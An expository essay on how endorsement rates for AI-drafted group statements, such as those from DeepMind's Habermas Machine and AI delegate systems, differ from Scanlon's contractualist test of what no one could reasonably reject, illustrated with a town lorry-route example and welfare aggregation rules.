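# Measured endorsement rates and the contractualist standard of what no one could reasonably reject

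## What an endorsement rate measures and what the contractualist standard asks

An endorsement rate is the share of people in a group who say they agree with a statement. It has gained a new use since large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, became good enough to write on a group's behalf. A model reads each member's views on an issue and drafts a group statement, which should express what the members can agree on. The members rate the draft, and the organisers count how many approve. A member who does not endorse it, for whatever reason, is a dissenter.

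Contractualism, whose best-known living defender is T. M. Scanlon, is the view in moral philosophy that principles are justified by what people could agree to, or could not reasonably reject, when each speaks for themselves. Because contractualists also talk about agreement, their standard seems a natural one for a group statement to meet. Applying it requires knowing whether anyone has a good enough objection to the statement, which a count of approvals does not settle.

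Endorsement rates and the contractualist standard are easily confused because of what people call drafted group statements and how they want to use them. The developers of drafting systems, including Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, present a statement that members endorse as the group's common ground. Researchers speak of "consensus statements", sometimes before any member has agreed to anything. For example, one prompt in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) has a language model rank candidate statements as it judges a given participant would. The resulting ranking is a prediction of endorsement, whereas an endorsement rate requires answers from actual people.

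Some researchers also want AI systems to act on what people agree to. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that these systems aim for the agreements people with diverging values would endorse under the right conditions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) leans towards a more demanding idea, that developers must be able to justify a system's goals and standards to each stakeholder on grounds that none can reasonably reject. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) adopts Scanlon's version for social robots and chatbots. A high endorsement rate does not show that a text meets either demand, so it would be a mistake to give the text to a system as its rule on that basis. How much the mistake matters depends on who bears the burdens. Where a system hardly affects outsiders,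 as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out, people who disagree can each run their own, but the mistake becomes a problem when one person's arrangement burdens others.

### Five residents and the night lorries

Five residents of a small town have to decide where lorries may drive after dark, and a language model drafts two statements for them. Statement A sends every lorry down one road, past one resident's bedroom. Statement B spreads the lorries across all the streets. Each resident rates both statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement), and a rating of 5 or more counts as endorsement.

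| | Ratings | Endorsement rate | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A: all lorries past one bedroom | 7, 7, 6, 6, 1 | 80% | 5.4 |
| Statement B: lorries on all streets | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100% | 5.0 |

An organiser who goes by the mean will choose A, and one who goes by the endorsement rate will choose B, though both have counted correctly. The endorsement rate records only whether each rating is at least 5. A's rate would still be 80 per cent if its four supporters had each rated it 5, or if the dissenter had rated it 4. The mean reflects how high or low each rating is, but it allows four people's high ratings to make up for the fifth person's 1.

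A rate also depends on wording. "Night traffic should be fair to everyone" would probably get five endorsements out of five without changing where the lorries go. The scoring rubric of *Agora* (2026), a tool that teaches people to find consensus by practising with AI personas, separates the quality of a consensus statement from its popular support. Its example is the claim that wages should be fair, which may attract high support but deserve a low quality score, while a proposal with definite mechanisms may attract low support but deserve a high score. Quality here includes specificity and justification. But a statement can be specific and give reasons while still sending every lorry past one person's bedroom.

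### Scanlon's formula and Rawls's original position

Scanlon first presented his theory in a 1982 article, "Contractualism and Utilitarianism", and elaborated it in later work (Cohen 2015, *The original position and Scanlon's contractualism*). Its central claim, in the version from his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other* quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, is that an act is wrong if it conflicts with any "set of principles" for governing conduct in general that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". The 1982 version had "system of rules" instead of "set of principles", and *Scanlon Sentence* (Lee 2011) keeps that earlier wording. "Informed" and "unforced" exclude agreement obtained by deceit or threats. Each person in the test is also looking for principles that others with the same aim could not reasonably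 reject, according to the passage from the 1998 book cited in *A Unified Moral Terrain?* (Everson 2007).

Under the contractualist standard, a person has a complaint against a principle when it would make life worse, in some way that matters, for someone in his or her position. A reasonable person withdraws the complaint if every alternative would put a heavier burden on someone else. A principle is non-rejectable when every alternative to it faces a stronger complaint from somebody. To test statement A, one has to read it as a principle, such as "a town may send all its night traffic past one household so that the other streets stay quiet", and ask what its general acceptance would mean for whoever lives in that house, regardless of the present occupant's name or temperament.

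In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls uses an imagined choice to find principles for the main institutions of a society. The opening chapter, reprinted in *A Theory of Justice Excerpts* (2015), replaces the traditional social compact with an "initial situation" that puts procedural constraints on the arguments people may use. This is the original position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes its main feature, the veil of ignorance: free and equal persons have to agree on principles of justice without knowing their own characteristics or their conceptions of the good life. Even a party who cares only about herself has to think about the worst position, because it might turn out to be hers. Rawls designed the device for institutions, but it would also bear on lorry routes, since someone who did not know which of the five houses was hers would think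 carefully about the one beside the road in statement A.

Rawls looks for principles that everyone would agree to if their knowledge were restricted. In Scanlon's test, people know who they are and where they live, and they take account of one another because they want to be able to justify themselves to one another. Scanlon has questioned whether reasoning about which position one might occupy adequately represents that concern.

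In AI research, "contractualism" covers more than Scanlon's standard. Levine and colleagues assume that the contract is meant to benefit everyone who joins, so each party expects to do better by joining than by taking its best outside option. They mention Scanlon's standard in a footnote as another candidate. The two standards can give different results, because a person with very poor outside options may gain from terms that she could still reasonably reject.

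### Actual and hypothetical agreement

The residents' ratings show whether they actually agree. Rawls's argument concerns a hypothetical agreement, the one people would reach under specified fair conditions. Much of the modern social-contract tradition also relies on hypothetical agreement, and *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000) discusses only theories of this type. An old objection to them is that a contract someone would have signed does not bind her as a signed one does. Whatever force a hypothetical agreement has must come from the conditions and from the reasons people would have under them.

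Scanlon has moved further from the idea of a contract. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), he says he somewhat regrets the name of his theory, because it suggests that morality rests on "some actual or hypothetical agreement between the affected parties". He bases morality instead on the reasons that individuals have to accept or reject principles. Those reasons exist whether or not anyone ever votes.

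In *Contractualism*, Suikkanen describes a simpler theory, on which right actions are the ones we could justify to others on grounds they actually accept, before he follows Scanlon in rejecting it. The theory would make rightness a tractable empirical matter, because we could ask people what they accept. It would also explain part of why anyone should bother to do the right thing, since people who accept each other's reasons get along. An endorsement rate has the same attractions. In Scanlon's view, the theory fails because some people do not think their own interests are as important as other people's. They are content with less and sometimes do not even object to bad treatment, so the theory would permit others to treat them badly.

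Suppose the resident beside the road is a person like that, and she rates statement A at 7 because she has given way to her neighbours all her life. A now has 100 per cent endorsement and a mean of 6.6. But her complaint doesn't depend on her rating. The lorries wake her as often as before, and anyone in her position could still reasonably reject A. Politika's *Rightness as Justifiability*, an introduction to Scanlon's theory, describes a worse case, in which someone misleads a person with low self-esteem into accepting her own mistreatment. Her acceptance does not make the treatment right, and the manipulation probably makes it worse.

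Actual endorsement still has some value. People usually know better than a philosopher or a language model what would trouble them, so a 1 on the form is a strong hint that someone should investigate. But people sometimes accept what they could reasonably reject, and sometimes refuse what they could not reasonably reject.

### Counting people and comparing reasons

A count is designed to treat all residents alike and their endorsements as interchangeable, and this approach has a respectable theory behind it. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) observes that most thinking about consent has concerned individuals, and studies formally how a society's consent to a set of options, such as the acceptable outputs of an AI system, might derive from the consent of its members. Such a procedure identifies what the members have collectively consented to.

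According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of Scanlon, contractualists compare each person's reasons for objecting to a principle with each other person's reasons for objecting to the alternatives, one pair at a time, and several lesser complaints cannot add up to outweigh a weightier one. In the freight case, the fifth resident's complaint against A is that all the town's night traffic passes her bedroom. Each of the others can complain that under B some of it passes his. None of these four complaints is individually as strong as hers, so she can reasonably reject A and the others cannot reasonably reject B. Even if ninety-nine residents out of a hundred endorsed A, her complaint would be just as strong, and she could still reasonably reject it.

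That verdict depends on how much a share of the lorries disturbs each household under B, which the ratings don't measure. If a single lorry at three in the morning ruins a night as thoroughly as twenty, all five residents have a complaint against B as serious as the fifth resident's complaint against A. Suikkanen explains that Scanlon lets numbers break ties of this kind. When the most serious complaints against two principles are equally strong, the principle that fewer people could complain about survives, which here would be statement A. The same ratings are compatible with either account of the noise. A row of 5s does suggest that the residents would find B bearable, but they may have given those ratings only because they were tired of the discussion.

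The contractualist question may also have no determinate answer. Scanlon allows that facts about reasons are perhaps not fully determinate, and that the same may then be true of judgments of right and wrong. An endorsement rate always has a value, which is useful to whoever has to pick a statement, but it does not make the question about reasons any more determinate.

Comparing reasons also differs from giving everyone the power to block a principle. Scanlon makes this distinction in objecting to the philosopher Gerald Gaus, whose theory requires that every citizen have sufficient reason, by that citizen's own standards, to prefer a moral principle to having no principle on the matter. Scanlon objects that, under this requirement, one person who does not care about certain others, or who thinks they do not deserve help, is enough to defeat a requirement to aid them. Under Scanlon's own test,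 whether a person's reasons suffice for rejecting a principle depends on the reasons that people in other positions have for wanting it.

In another version of the town, the ratings are the same but the road in statement A has no houses on it. Under A the lorries go round through empty fields and disturb nobody, while under B some of them still go down every street. The fifth resident rates A at 1 because she has noticed that the others want it badly, and she hopes they will pay her to change her mind. A still has an endorsement rate of 80 per cent and a mean rating of 5.4, and B still has 100 per cent and 5.0, so an organiser who goes by the endorsement rate will again choose B.

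Her objection to A rests on what she could get for withdrawing it, not on how A would affect someone living where she lives. Holding out may be rational as a bargaining move, but being reasonable, in the sense that *Rightness as Justifiability* takes from Scanlon, means giving weight to other people's claims for their own sake and not only when it benefits you. Purely selfish opposition therefore does not show that a principle is unjustifiable. Nor can she count the payment she forgoes as a loss like any other, because each of her neighbours could also demand payment for his agreement, and all of them would have reason to reject a principle that allowed this. Without her complaint, nobody has an objection to A of similar weight to each resident's complaint about the lorries that B would bring under the window. So in this town the residents could reasonably reject B, which all five endorse,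 but not A, which has a dissenter.

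## How a machine-drafted statement gets its endorsement rate

The five residents in the lorry example rated two finished drafts. In working systems, a language model writes many more drafts than people see, and a second model helps decide which ones they rate. These earlier steps affect what the endorsement rate means.

Much of the evidence about the process comes from two studies at DeepMind, the AI laboratory now called Google DeepMind. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to write statements that small groups in the United Kingdom would approve. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) develops that work into the Habermas Machine and reports experiments with 5,734 participants.

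Both teams built on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022, and had collected their data by August 2023. Far more capable models have since replaced Chinchilla, so the percentages below come from older systems. But a newer model would not necessarily win more approval without further training. Tessler and colleagues found evidence that their specially trained Chinchilla system did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and more recent model that they had only prompted.

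### From private opinions to a final choice

In a Habermas Machine session, about five people consider one question at a time, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person has five minutes to write a private opinion. The opinions averaged 65 words and usually included a justification, so the machine receives people's reasons along with their positions.

A generative model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. A smaller model, the "personalized reward model", then predicts how each member would rank them. It learned from earlier participants' rankings to estimate how much a person with a given opinion would agree with a given statement. The system treats the predicted rankings as equally weighted ballots and picks the winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule for rankings.

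The members have not voted on anything yet. If the reward model underestimates how much the fifth resident minds the noise, it will place drafts that send lorries past her house too high in her predicted ranking, and a draft that would have spared her the noise may lose before she can read it.

The machine repeats the simulated election to produce several first drafts. The members separately rate how strongly they endorse each draft and how good its argument is, and rank the drafts by how much they agree with them. The Schulze method again picks a winner, this time from real rankings. Every member then writes a private critique of the winning draft. The machine uses the critiques, the opinions and that draft to write revised statements, which the members also rate and rank. Finally, they choose between the best first draft and the best revised one, and answer a short survey on whether the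 process affected their views. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The members never speak to one another. Tessler and colleagues compare the machine to a mediator who meets each party alone before making a proposal. They named the machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, though critics dispute that optimising for consensus fits his theory.

In the 2022 procedure, members rated statements for agreement and quality on a seven-point scale, with no critiques or rankings. The system used a formula that combined their predicted levels of agreement to choose which drafts to show them.

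### How often a divided group endorsed one statement

Bakker and colleagues recruited a total of 3,211 people in 746 groups for training and testing. Before writing an opinion, each person rated a position statement, which was the question turned into a claim, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads." In the main test, about half the rounds were divisive, meaning the group had members on both sides of the claim. The divisive rounds are the better test because the others had no initial split for a statement to bridge.

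In 40.8 per cent of the divisive rounds, a statement from the main model won unanimous support, meaning that every member at least somewhat agreed with it. The model put two statements to each group, and a round apparently counted if either one succeeded. If so, neither statement had everyone's support in the other 59.2 per cent. The threshold was also fairly low. Statement B, which all five residents rated 5, would have met it.

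In an appendix, Bakker and colleagues suggest that "consent" may be a better word for what they measured in these statements. The word fits an endorsement rate well, but a resident who endorses a statement because she has always given way to her neighbours would also count as consenting.

Most of the paper's comparisons use win rates. To calculate one, the researchers averaged each group's agreement ratings for two models' statements and counted how often one model had the higher average, leaving out ties. The main model beat versions of Chinchilla that relied on prompting alone in more than 70 per cent of comparisons.

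The researchers also compared the model's statements with group members' own written opinions. Participants agreed more with the average model statement than with the average opinion 78 per cent of the time, and more with their favourite statement than with their favourite opinion 65 per cent of the time. On topics that the training data did not cover, the figures were 76 and 59.5 per cent. The people who wrote the opinions had no reason to look for wording the others could accept, which probably made their opinions easier to beat. A win rate also does not show how much anybody agreed, because a statement that everyone rates 3 beats one that everyone rates 2 even if nobody endorses either.

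The model also won when the researchers compared groups by their lowest rating instead of their average, so it was not raising the average by making statements less acceptable to the strongest dissenter. The lowest rating comes closest to what a contractualist would want to know, since it comes from the person who likes the statement least. But that person need not have the weightiest complaint. In the town where the road ran through empty fields, the lowest rating came from the resident who was hoping for a payment. Bakker and colleagues also tried choosing drafts by the lowest predicted rating in the group instead of the average, and found no reliable difference in how members rated the results.

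To test whether the model was responding to its particular group, the researchers sometimes withheld one or two of the five opinions from it without telling the members. Members whose opinions were withheld rated the resulting statements 0.47 points lower for agreement than members whose opinions were included (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). The two groups' quality ratings hardly differed, so the lower agreement was not simply a reaction to worse writing. An organiser who leaves some members out of the drafting should therefore expect more dissent from them.

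Half a point is still a modest loss on a seven-point scale. This may be because group members often thought alike, so a statement written for four of them also suited the fifth. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been homogeneous enough to inflate agreement. Members left out of the drafting could still rate the statement, but its endorsement rate doesn't include people it would affect who weren't invited to the group.

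Everyone rated each statement twice, and the researchers also excluded participants whose two sets of ratings were too inconsistent. This removed 523 of the 1,687 participants in the evaluation data, or 31 per cent. The filter makes sense for comparing models, because many of these people were probably answering carelessly. But a town council that applied the same filter would be deciding whose disagreement counts.

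### Endorsing, preferring, agreeing and accepting

A group member can endorse the statement, prefer it to another draft, agree with the others on the underlying issue, or accept the statement as a fair record of the group's disagreement. Reports of these experiments can easily confuse these four responses. The fifth resident could give any of them and still object to statement A, which sends every lorry past her bedroom.

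| What the member does | The question it answers | How the fifth resident could do it and still object to statement A |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a statement | Do you agree with this text? | She agrees that night traffic should be fair to everyone. |
| Prefers a draft | Which of these two texts do you like better? | She prefers A with a speed limit to A without one. |
| Agrees on the issue | Which side are you on? | She agrees with her neighbours that the town needs night deliveries. |
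| Accepts a record of disagreement | Does this text describe fairly where each of you stands? | She accepts a text recording that four residents want a single road and one objects to the noise. |

The best-known result of the 2024 study is that participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and a human mediator's 44 per cent. Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group its mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for each statement that the group liked best. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) restates the result as more than 56 per cent of participants preferring AI statements, but the figure is a share of choices. The same person could choose the machine's statement on one question and the mediator's on the next.

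The mediators were not professionals, and the machine's statements were longer than theirs, at about 126 words compared with 105. Participants preferred the machine's statements and also endorsed them more strongly, and the difference in endorsement remained when the researchers controlled for length. But preference does not imply endorsement, because participants had to prefer one statement even if they disliked both.

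In three other cohorts, members preferred the revised statement to the first draft between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. They might have liked it only because it came last, after the effort of writing a critique. To test this, Tessler and colleagues had another 245 people write critiques and then rank new statements, some from a machine that had read the critiques and some from one that had not. The groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher. Writing critiques evidently improves the draft in the group's view, which is a point in favour of the procedure.

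Surveys before and after the whole session measured agreement on the issue. In the first main cohort, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent, and the other two cohorts showed similar shifts. These groups were unanimous on a question, such as whether taxes are too high, but may not have been unanimous on a statement. The 40.8 per cent figure from 2022 instead measures unanimous support for a text in groups whose members had started on different sides.

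When 372 people only read and rated one another's opinions, their groups were no closer to agreement afterwards. Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people recruited to be representative of the UK population. Views moved in a common direction across groups on five of the nine questions. For example, support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change.

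Participants often endorsed a group statement without thinking they had changed their minds. In the surveys at the end of each question, they reported no change of view 60.3 per cent of the time and a move towards the group's opinion 30.1 per cent of the time. Yet 66.6 per cent of the time they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. Because 60.3 and 66.6 per cent add up to more than 100, participants must have both reported no change of view and preferred the group statement in roughly a quarter of cases or more.

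Tessler and colleagues themselves raise the fourth possibility, that people may endorse a statement as a kind of "settled disagreement" because they believe it came out of a fair process, without fully sharing its view. Their endorsement question was "do you personally agree with this statement?", and a member who thought the statement fairly summarized a divided group's views could reasonably have answered yes.

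A group of 155 outside judges compared the machine's statements with the human mediators', including on fairness. They rated the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's perspective. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The fourth meaning matters a great deal when someone wants to act on a statement. If all five residents endorse a text that records the fifth resident's objection, the council has learned that the record is accurate, but it does not have her agreement to the lorries.

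### What happened to minority views

In the three main cohorts, 803 of 1,047 rounds, about 77 per cent, began with some disagreement in the group. Tessler and colleagues measured how far the machine's statements leaned towards each side using a sentence encoder, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they encoded a sentence that agreed with the position statement and one that disagreed, and drew a line between the two. They then placed every opinion and group statement along the line, and used these positions to estimate how much weight the minority's opinions had in each group statement.

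The minority made up 29 per cent of the group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts, in proportion to its size, and 0.36 in the revised drafts. Tessler and colleagues think that the first draft tends to appeal to the majority, the minority then criticises it, and the revision moves towards the minority in response. Groups also preferred the revised drafts, so the extra weight does not seem to have reduced the statements' wider support.

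The members' own positions tended to move the other way, towards the majority. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the initial minority in 20 to 26 per cent. Average ratings also shifted towards the majority's position. Tessler and colleagues checked whether members were just following the statements they had read, and found no relationship between how many of those statements leaned towards the majority and how far members moved in that direction. They infer that the content of the statements changed people's minds. The main text does not establish which arguments did so, or whether anyone in the minority gave in because they were outnumbered.

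So the minority had more influence on the text than its numbers would suggest, but it still lost ground in the group more often than it gained any. The 0.36 figure is good evidence that the machine does not just write down what most members think. But it measures where a statement falls between yes and no, and a statement can move towards the fifth resident without helping her. For example, a revision might add that the town values quiet streets and regrets any disturbance, but still let every lorry pass her window. The measurement is also rough, because the encoder's scores for members' opinions accounted for only 41 per cent of the variation in the members' own ratings of the issue.

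*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay on the Habermas Machine, describes the weighting in the first drafts as fair representation and says the machine came to "over-weight" minority viewpoints after the critiques. Both descriptions assume that a view deserves weight in proportion to the number of people who hold it. If the weight should depend on people's reasons instead, a weight of 0.36 might be far too little for the fifth resident and far too much for a minority whose objection was slight. Contractualists disagree about whether the number of people on one side may ever outweigh a serious objection on the other, but they would all want to know what the objection was.

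### Why the remaining dissenters dissented

Neither article's main text reports why people rejected the final statements. Bakker and colleagues also write that "we do not know exactly why the statements are preferred". They suggest that their model's statements may just have been more sensible or better written in general.

The order of the steps helps to explain the gap. In 2022, members gave their reasons before the model had drafted anything, and afterwards only rated the results. In 2024, they wrote critiques, but only of the winning first draft. They then rated and ranked the revised statements, made a final choice, and answered a survey on whether their views had changed. A member who still disagreed could give a low rating, but the protocol in the main text has no step for explaining what was still wrong.

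People could therefore give a 2 on the final form for very different reasons. One might have to bear a burden that others escape, like the resident beside the road. Another might have misread the statement, or have wanted it to cover a different subject. Someone else might object to letting a computer draft political statements at all. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the texts, and Tessler and colleagues accept that some people may have a principled aversion to this. Only some of these people could reasonably reject the statement, but each 2 lowers the endorsement rate by the same amount.

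Some of the reasons may be recoverable. Tessler and colleagues have published the human feedback data they used to train and evaluate the machine. A researcher could read the first-draft critiques from members who gave the revised statement a low rating, and check whether the revision dealt with their objections. This would miss any new objections to the revision. An organiser could catch those by asking everyone who rejects the final draft to say why. This would add a minute or two to a 15-minute round, and somebody would then have to judge the answers.

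### Delegates that approve on people's behalf

Researchers on several projects in 2025 and 2026 have asked whether an AI system could take a member's place in the process. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained smaller versions of Chinchilla to write the critiques that particular people would have written. They had data from 1,662 rounds with human participants. In rounds held out from training, they replaced either one member's critique or everyone's with critiques from the models, and let the mediator revise its draft in response.

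When trained delegates stood in for people, those people's predicted agreement fell little or not at all. But no human rated the new statements. One model wrote the objections, another revised the statement in response, and a third estimated whether the absent person would agree. Jarrett and colleagues recognise that human endorsement would be stronger evidence. They intend the delegates for simulations and do not propose them as substitutes for human accountability.

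One example shows how a delegate can lose a participant's objection. The participant accepted that some tax on wealth should be mandatory, but warned that a severe one would drive wealthy people and their money abroad. The smaller trained delegate, writing on this person's behalf, agreed with the draft and praised it for capturing the nuances of the issue. The larger one kept the warning. If the smaller delegate had taken part in a real round, the mediator would have received its praise instead of the participant's warning.

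Jarrett and colleagues also observed that the mediator disregards outlier critiques. They think this is probably why replacing one member's critique, even with one from an untrained delegate, had only a limited effect on the final statement. The observation is hard to reconcile with Tessler and colleagues' finding that minorities received extra weight, since the mediator came from the same line of work. Both findings could be right, because the minority weight is an average over many groups, some of which had two dissenters making similar points, and an untrained delegate's critique may have been odd rather than forceful. But if the mediator disregards a critique because nobody else makes the same point, a lone dissenter is the person most likely to be disadvantaged.

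Members might also behave differently if they knew a delegate would speak for them. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) treats the AI as a member's representative and analyses members' strategic decisions theoretically, whereas most earlier work on AI in group decisions relied on experiments.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI delegates already take part in group discussions for their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It can then join discussions by itself, write an opinion in the user's name, propose group statements and rank everyone's proposals. The site applies the Schulze method to the agents' rankings to pick the winning statement. At the time of the report, the site had 140 discussions, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Users may not know about most of the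 discussions their agents have joined.

The site presents the winner as a consensus statement, but the statement has no endorsement rate because the users have not said whether they agree with it. The agents' votes are also partly placeholders, because the site inserts each newly proposed statement in the middle of every existing ranking. That position counts towards the result until the agent reconsiders it.

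There is some evidence that the agents sound more alike than their users would. Low and colleagues scored how similar in meaning the opinions within a discussion were, with higher scores meaning more similar. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, against 0.649 for opinions written after the agent had interviewed its user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. The interview group contained only 33 opinions, and its members may have differed from other users in other ways. Still, if a language model fills the gaps in its notes with what language models usually write, the agents will agree with each other more than their users do.

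Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using other language models as judges. The site's own method produced the statements that best represented the agents. A single model told to be specific produced the most practical statements, but they represented the agents' views less well. Statements close to everyone's view tended to use general language, and naming an actor or a deadline meant taking a position that some agents would not endorse. This fits the example of "night traffic should be fair to everyone", which wins approval because it doesn't settle anything, though the comparison covered only ten discussions and no human judged the results.

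*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports that critics of AI mediation want participants to be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them, and concludes from their work that endorsement alone is an insufficient measure of deliberative quality. On Habermolt, users can already inspect and edit everything their agents produce, and a weekly email points them to the action most likely to have misrepresented them. The site's own agents had submitted opinions for 91 users, 8 of whom had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked, so the lack of revisions can't count as approval.

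Even users who objected sometimes failed to get their objection across. One user responded to an opinion favouring world government by complaining that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent's new version conceded this point but still favoured world government, and the user gave up without saving it. Unless the user withdrew the original opinion, it remains in that discussion under their name.

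## Turning individual ratings into one group score

A scoring rule helps choose which of several drafts will represent a group. It turns the members' ratings or rankings into one score for each draft, or directly into a winner. The Habermas Machine applies its rule twice, first to predicted rankings and then to people's real ones. The choice of rule can determine who bears the burden. In the lorry example, some rules select statement A, which sends all the traffic past one bedroom, and others select statement B, which spreads it across every street.

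### One formula for the mean, the product and the minimum

Bakker and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, took their rule from welfare economics, which studies how to judge an outcome for a whole society from what it means for each member. The formula combines the ratings u₁ to uₙ of n people:

$$W_\alpha = \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

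The organiser chooses α, the degree of inequality aversion. The higher α is, the more a single low rating lowers the group's score. Bakker and colleagues, citing the economist Hervé Moulin, note that any welfare function meeting six desirable axioms belongs to the family defined by α.

At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary mean. At α = 1 it would divide by zero, so economists use its limit, the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of all n ratings. As α increases toward infinity, the score approaches the lowest rating in the group.

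| Rule | Statement A (7, 7, 6, 6, 1) | Statement B (5, 5, 5, 5, 5) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (α = 0) | 5.40 | 5.00 | A |
| α = 0.5 | 5.01 | 5.00 | A |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 4.46 | 5.00 | B |
| α = 2 | 3.09 | 5.00 | B |
| Minimum (α = ∞) | 1.00 | 5.00 | B |
| Head-to-head vote | 4 votes | 1 vote | A |

B scores 5 at every value of α because everyone gave it the same rating. At α = 0.5, averaging the square roots of A's ratings and squaring the result gives a score of about 5.009, so A ranks above B. The order flips at roughly α = 0.51, so raising α from 0.5 to 0.52 would change the organiser's choice from A, which sends every lorry past one house, to B.

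The organiser can't use the ratings to choose α, because the choice depends on a moral view about how much more it matters to satisfy the least satisfied person. Researchers also number the scale differently. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which applies welfare functions to training a model on several parties' preferences, α = 0 gives the geometric mean, whereas for Bakker and colleagues it gives the ordinary mean.

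The geometric mean protects the fifth resident only when she has few opponents. If A had eight supporters instead of four, half rating it 7 and half 6, its geometric mean would rise to about 5.3 and it would beat B. With enough supporters, A would win at any finite α. Only the minimum gives the fifth resident's rating the same effect however many neighbours she has. Bakker and colleagues call the minimum rule "Rawlsian", though choosing the draft whose lowest rating is highest is not the same as finding what Rawls's parties would agree to.

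### What the rules assume about ratings

An organiser who uses the mean has to assume that a step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as a step from 6 to 7, and that one person's step is worth as much as another's. Bakker and colleagues make this assumption openly, "for simplicity". Because the labels on their seven-point form only rank the answers, they repeated their main comparisons with each group's median rating and reached the same conclusions. In the town, A has a median of 6 and B of 5. A's median would still be 6 if the fifth resident had rated it anywhere from 1 to 6, so the median is even less sensitive to her rating than the mean is.

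Using the minimum rating requires less information, because the organiser has to know only that one resident's 1 is worse than another's 5, not how much worse. But the rule ignores every rating except the lowest. A draft that four people rated 7 and one rated 4 would lose to B, and a resident who never rates anything above 3 would decide most comparisons between drafts.

The geometric mean depends on where the scale starts. Suppose the form had the same seven labels but numbered them from 5 to 11. A's ratings would become 11, 11, 10, 10 and 5, with a product of 60,500, while B's five 9s would have a product of 59,049. A would now win, though nobody's opinion had changed. In bargaining theory, where the product rule comes from, zero stands for what each party gets if the talks fail, but a rating form has no such zero point.

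People can also exaggerate their ratings. If the fifth resident really thought A deserved a 2, an honest rating would give A a product of 3,528 against B's 3,125, and A would win. By rating A 1 instead, she halves its product and B wins. Under the mean, she could bring B level with A at 5.4 by also raising her rating of B from 5 to 7.

### Choosing by rankings

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* gives both problems as reasons for caution about welfare functions. It calls the idea that one person's strength of preference can be weighed directly against another's a "questionable assumption", and warns that participants might gain by overstating their views. The Habermas Machine instead uses rankings, which record only the order in which each member places the drafts, so the organiser never has to compare one person's feelings with another's. The fifth resident's ballot would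 still rank B above A however much she exaggerated her preference.

With two drafts, the ranking method is a majority vote, which A wins by 4 to 1. With three or more, majorities can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Schulze method resolves such cycles. It first counts how many people prefer each draft in every pair. A draft that beats all the others wins outright.

Suppose there are nine residents and a third draft, C, which bans lorries at night. Four residents rank the drafts A, B, C, three rank them C, A, B, and two rank them B, C, A. Then A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The method compares chains of victories, counting each chain as strong as its weakest victory. A's strongest chain to C runs through B and has a strength of 6, while C's strongest chain to A is its direct win, with a strength of 5. A therefore finishes above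 C, although five of the nine residents prefer C. A also finishes above B, by 7 to 5, and wins. If only five residents rank the three drafts, without ties, a three-way circle always leaves at least two drafts level, so the system needs a tie-break rule.

Rankings avoid comparing how strongly people feel by discarding that information. The fifth resident rates B four points above A, and two of her neighbours rate A one point above B, but a ranking counts each of these preferences equally. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* points out that designers could change the aggregation rule to amplify minority voices. They would then have to decide which minorities to amplify, and a ranking has no information that would help them choose.

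### Scores that require support from every group

Some organisers sort people into groups and look for statements that every group supports. The best-known tool for this is Polis, an open-source platform whose users write short comments and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) explains that Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each comment, scoring an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It then uses standard statistical methods to sort people who voted alike into clusters called opinion groups. The main method is K-means, according to *Clustering Algorithms* by The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis.

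The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* presents group-informed consensus as the way to find common ground between opinion groups. Polis calculates it by estimating the share of each group that agrees with a comment and multiplying the shares together. Like the geometric mean, the score drops sharply if any one share is low, but it combines the agreement rates of groups instead of the ratings of individuals.

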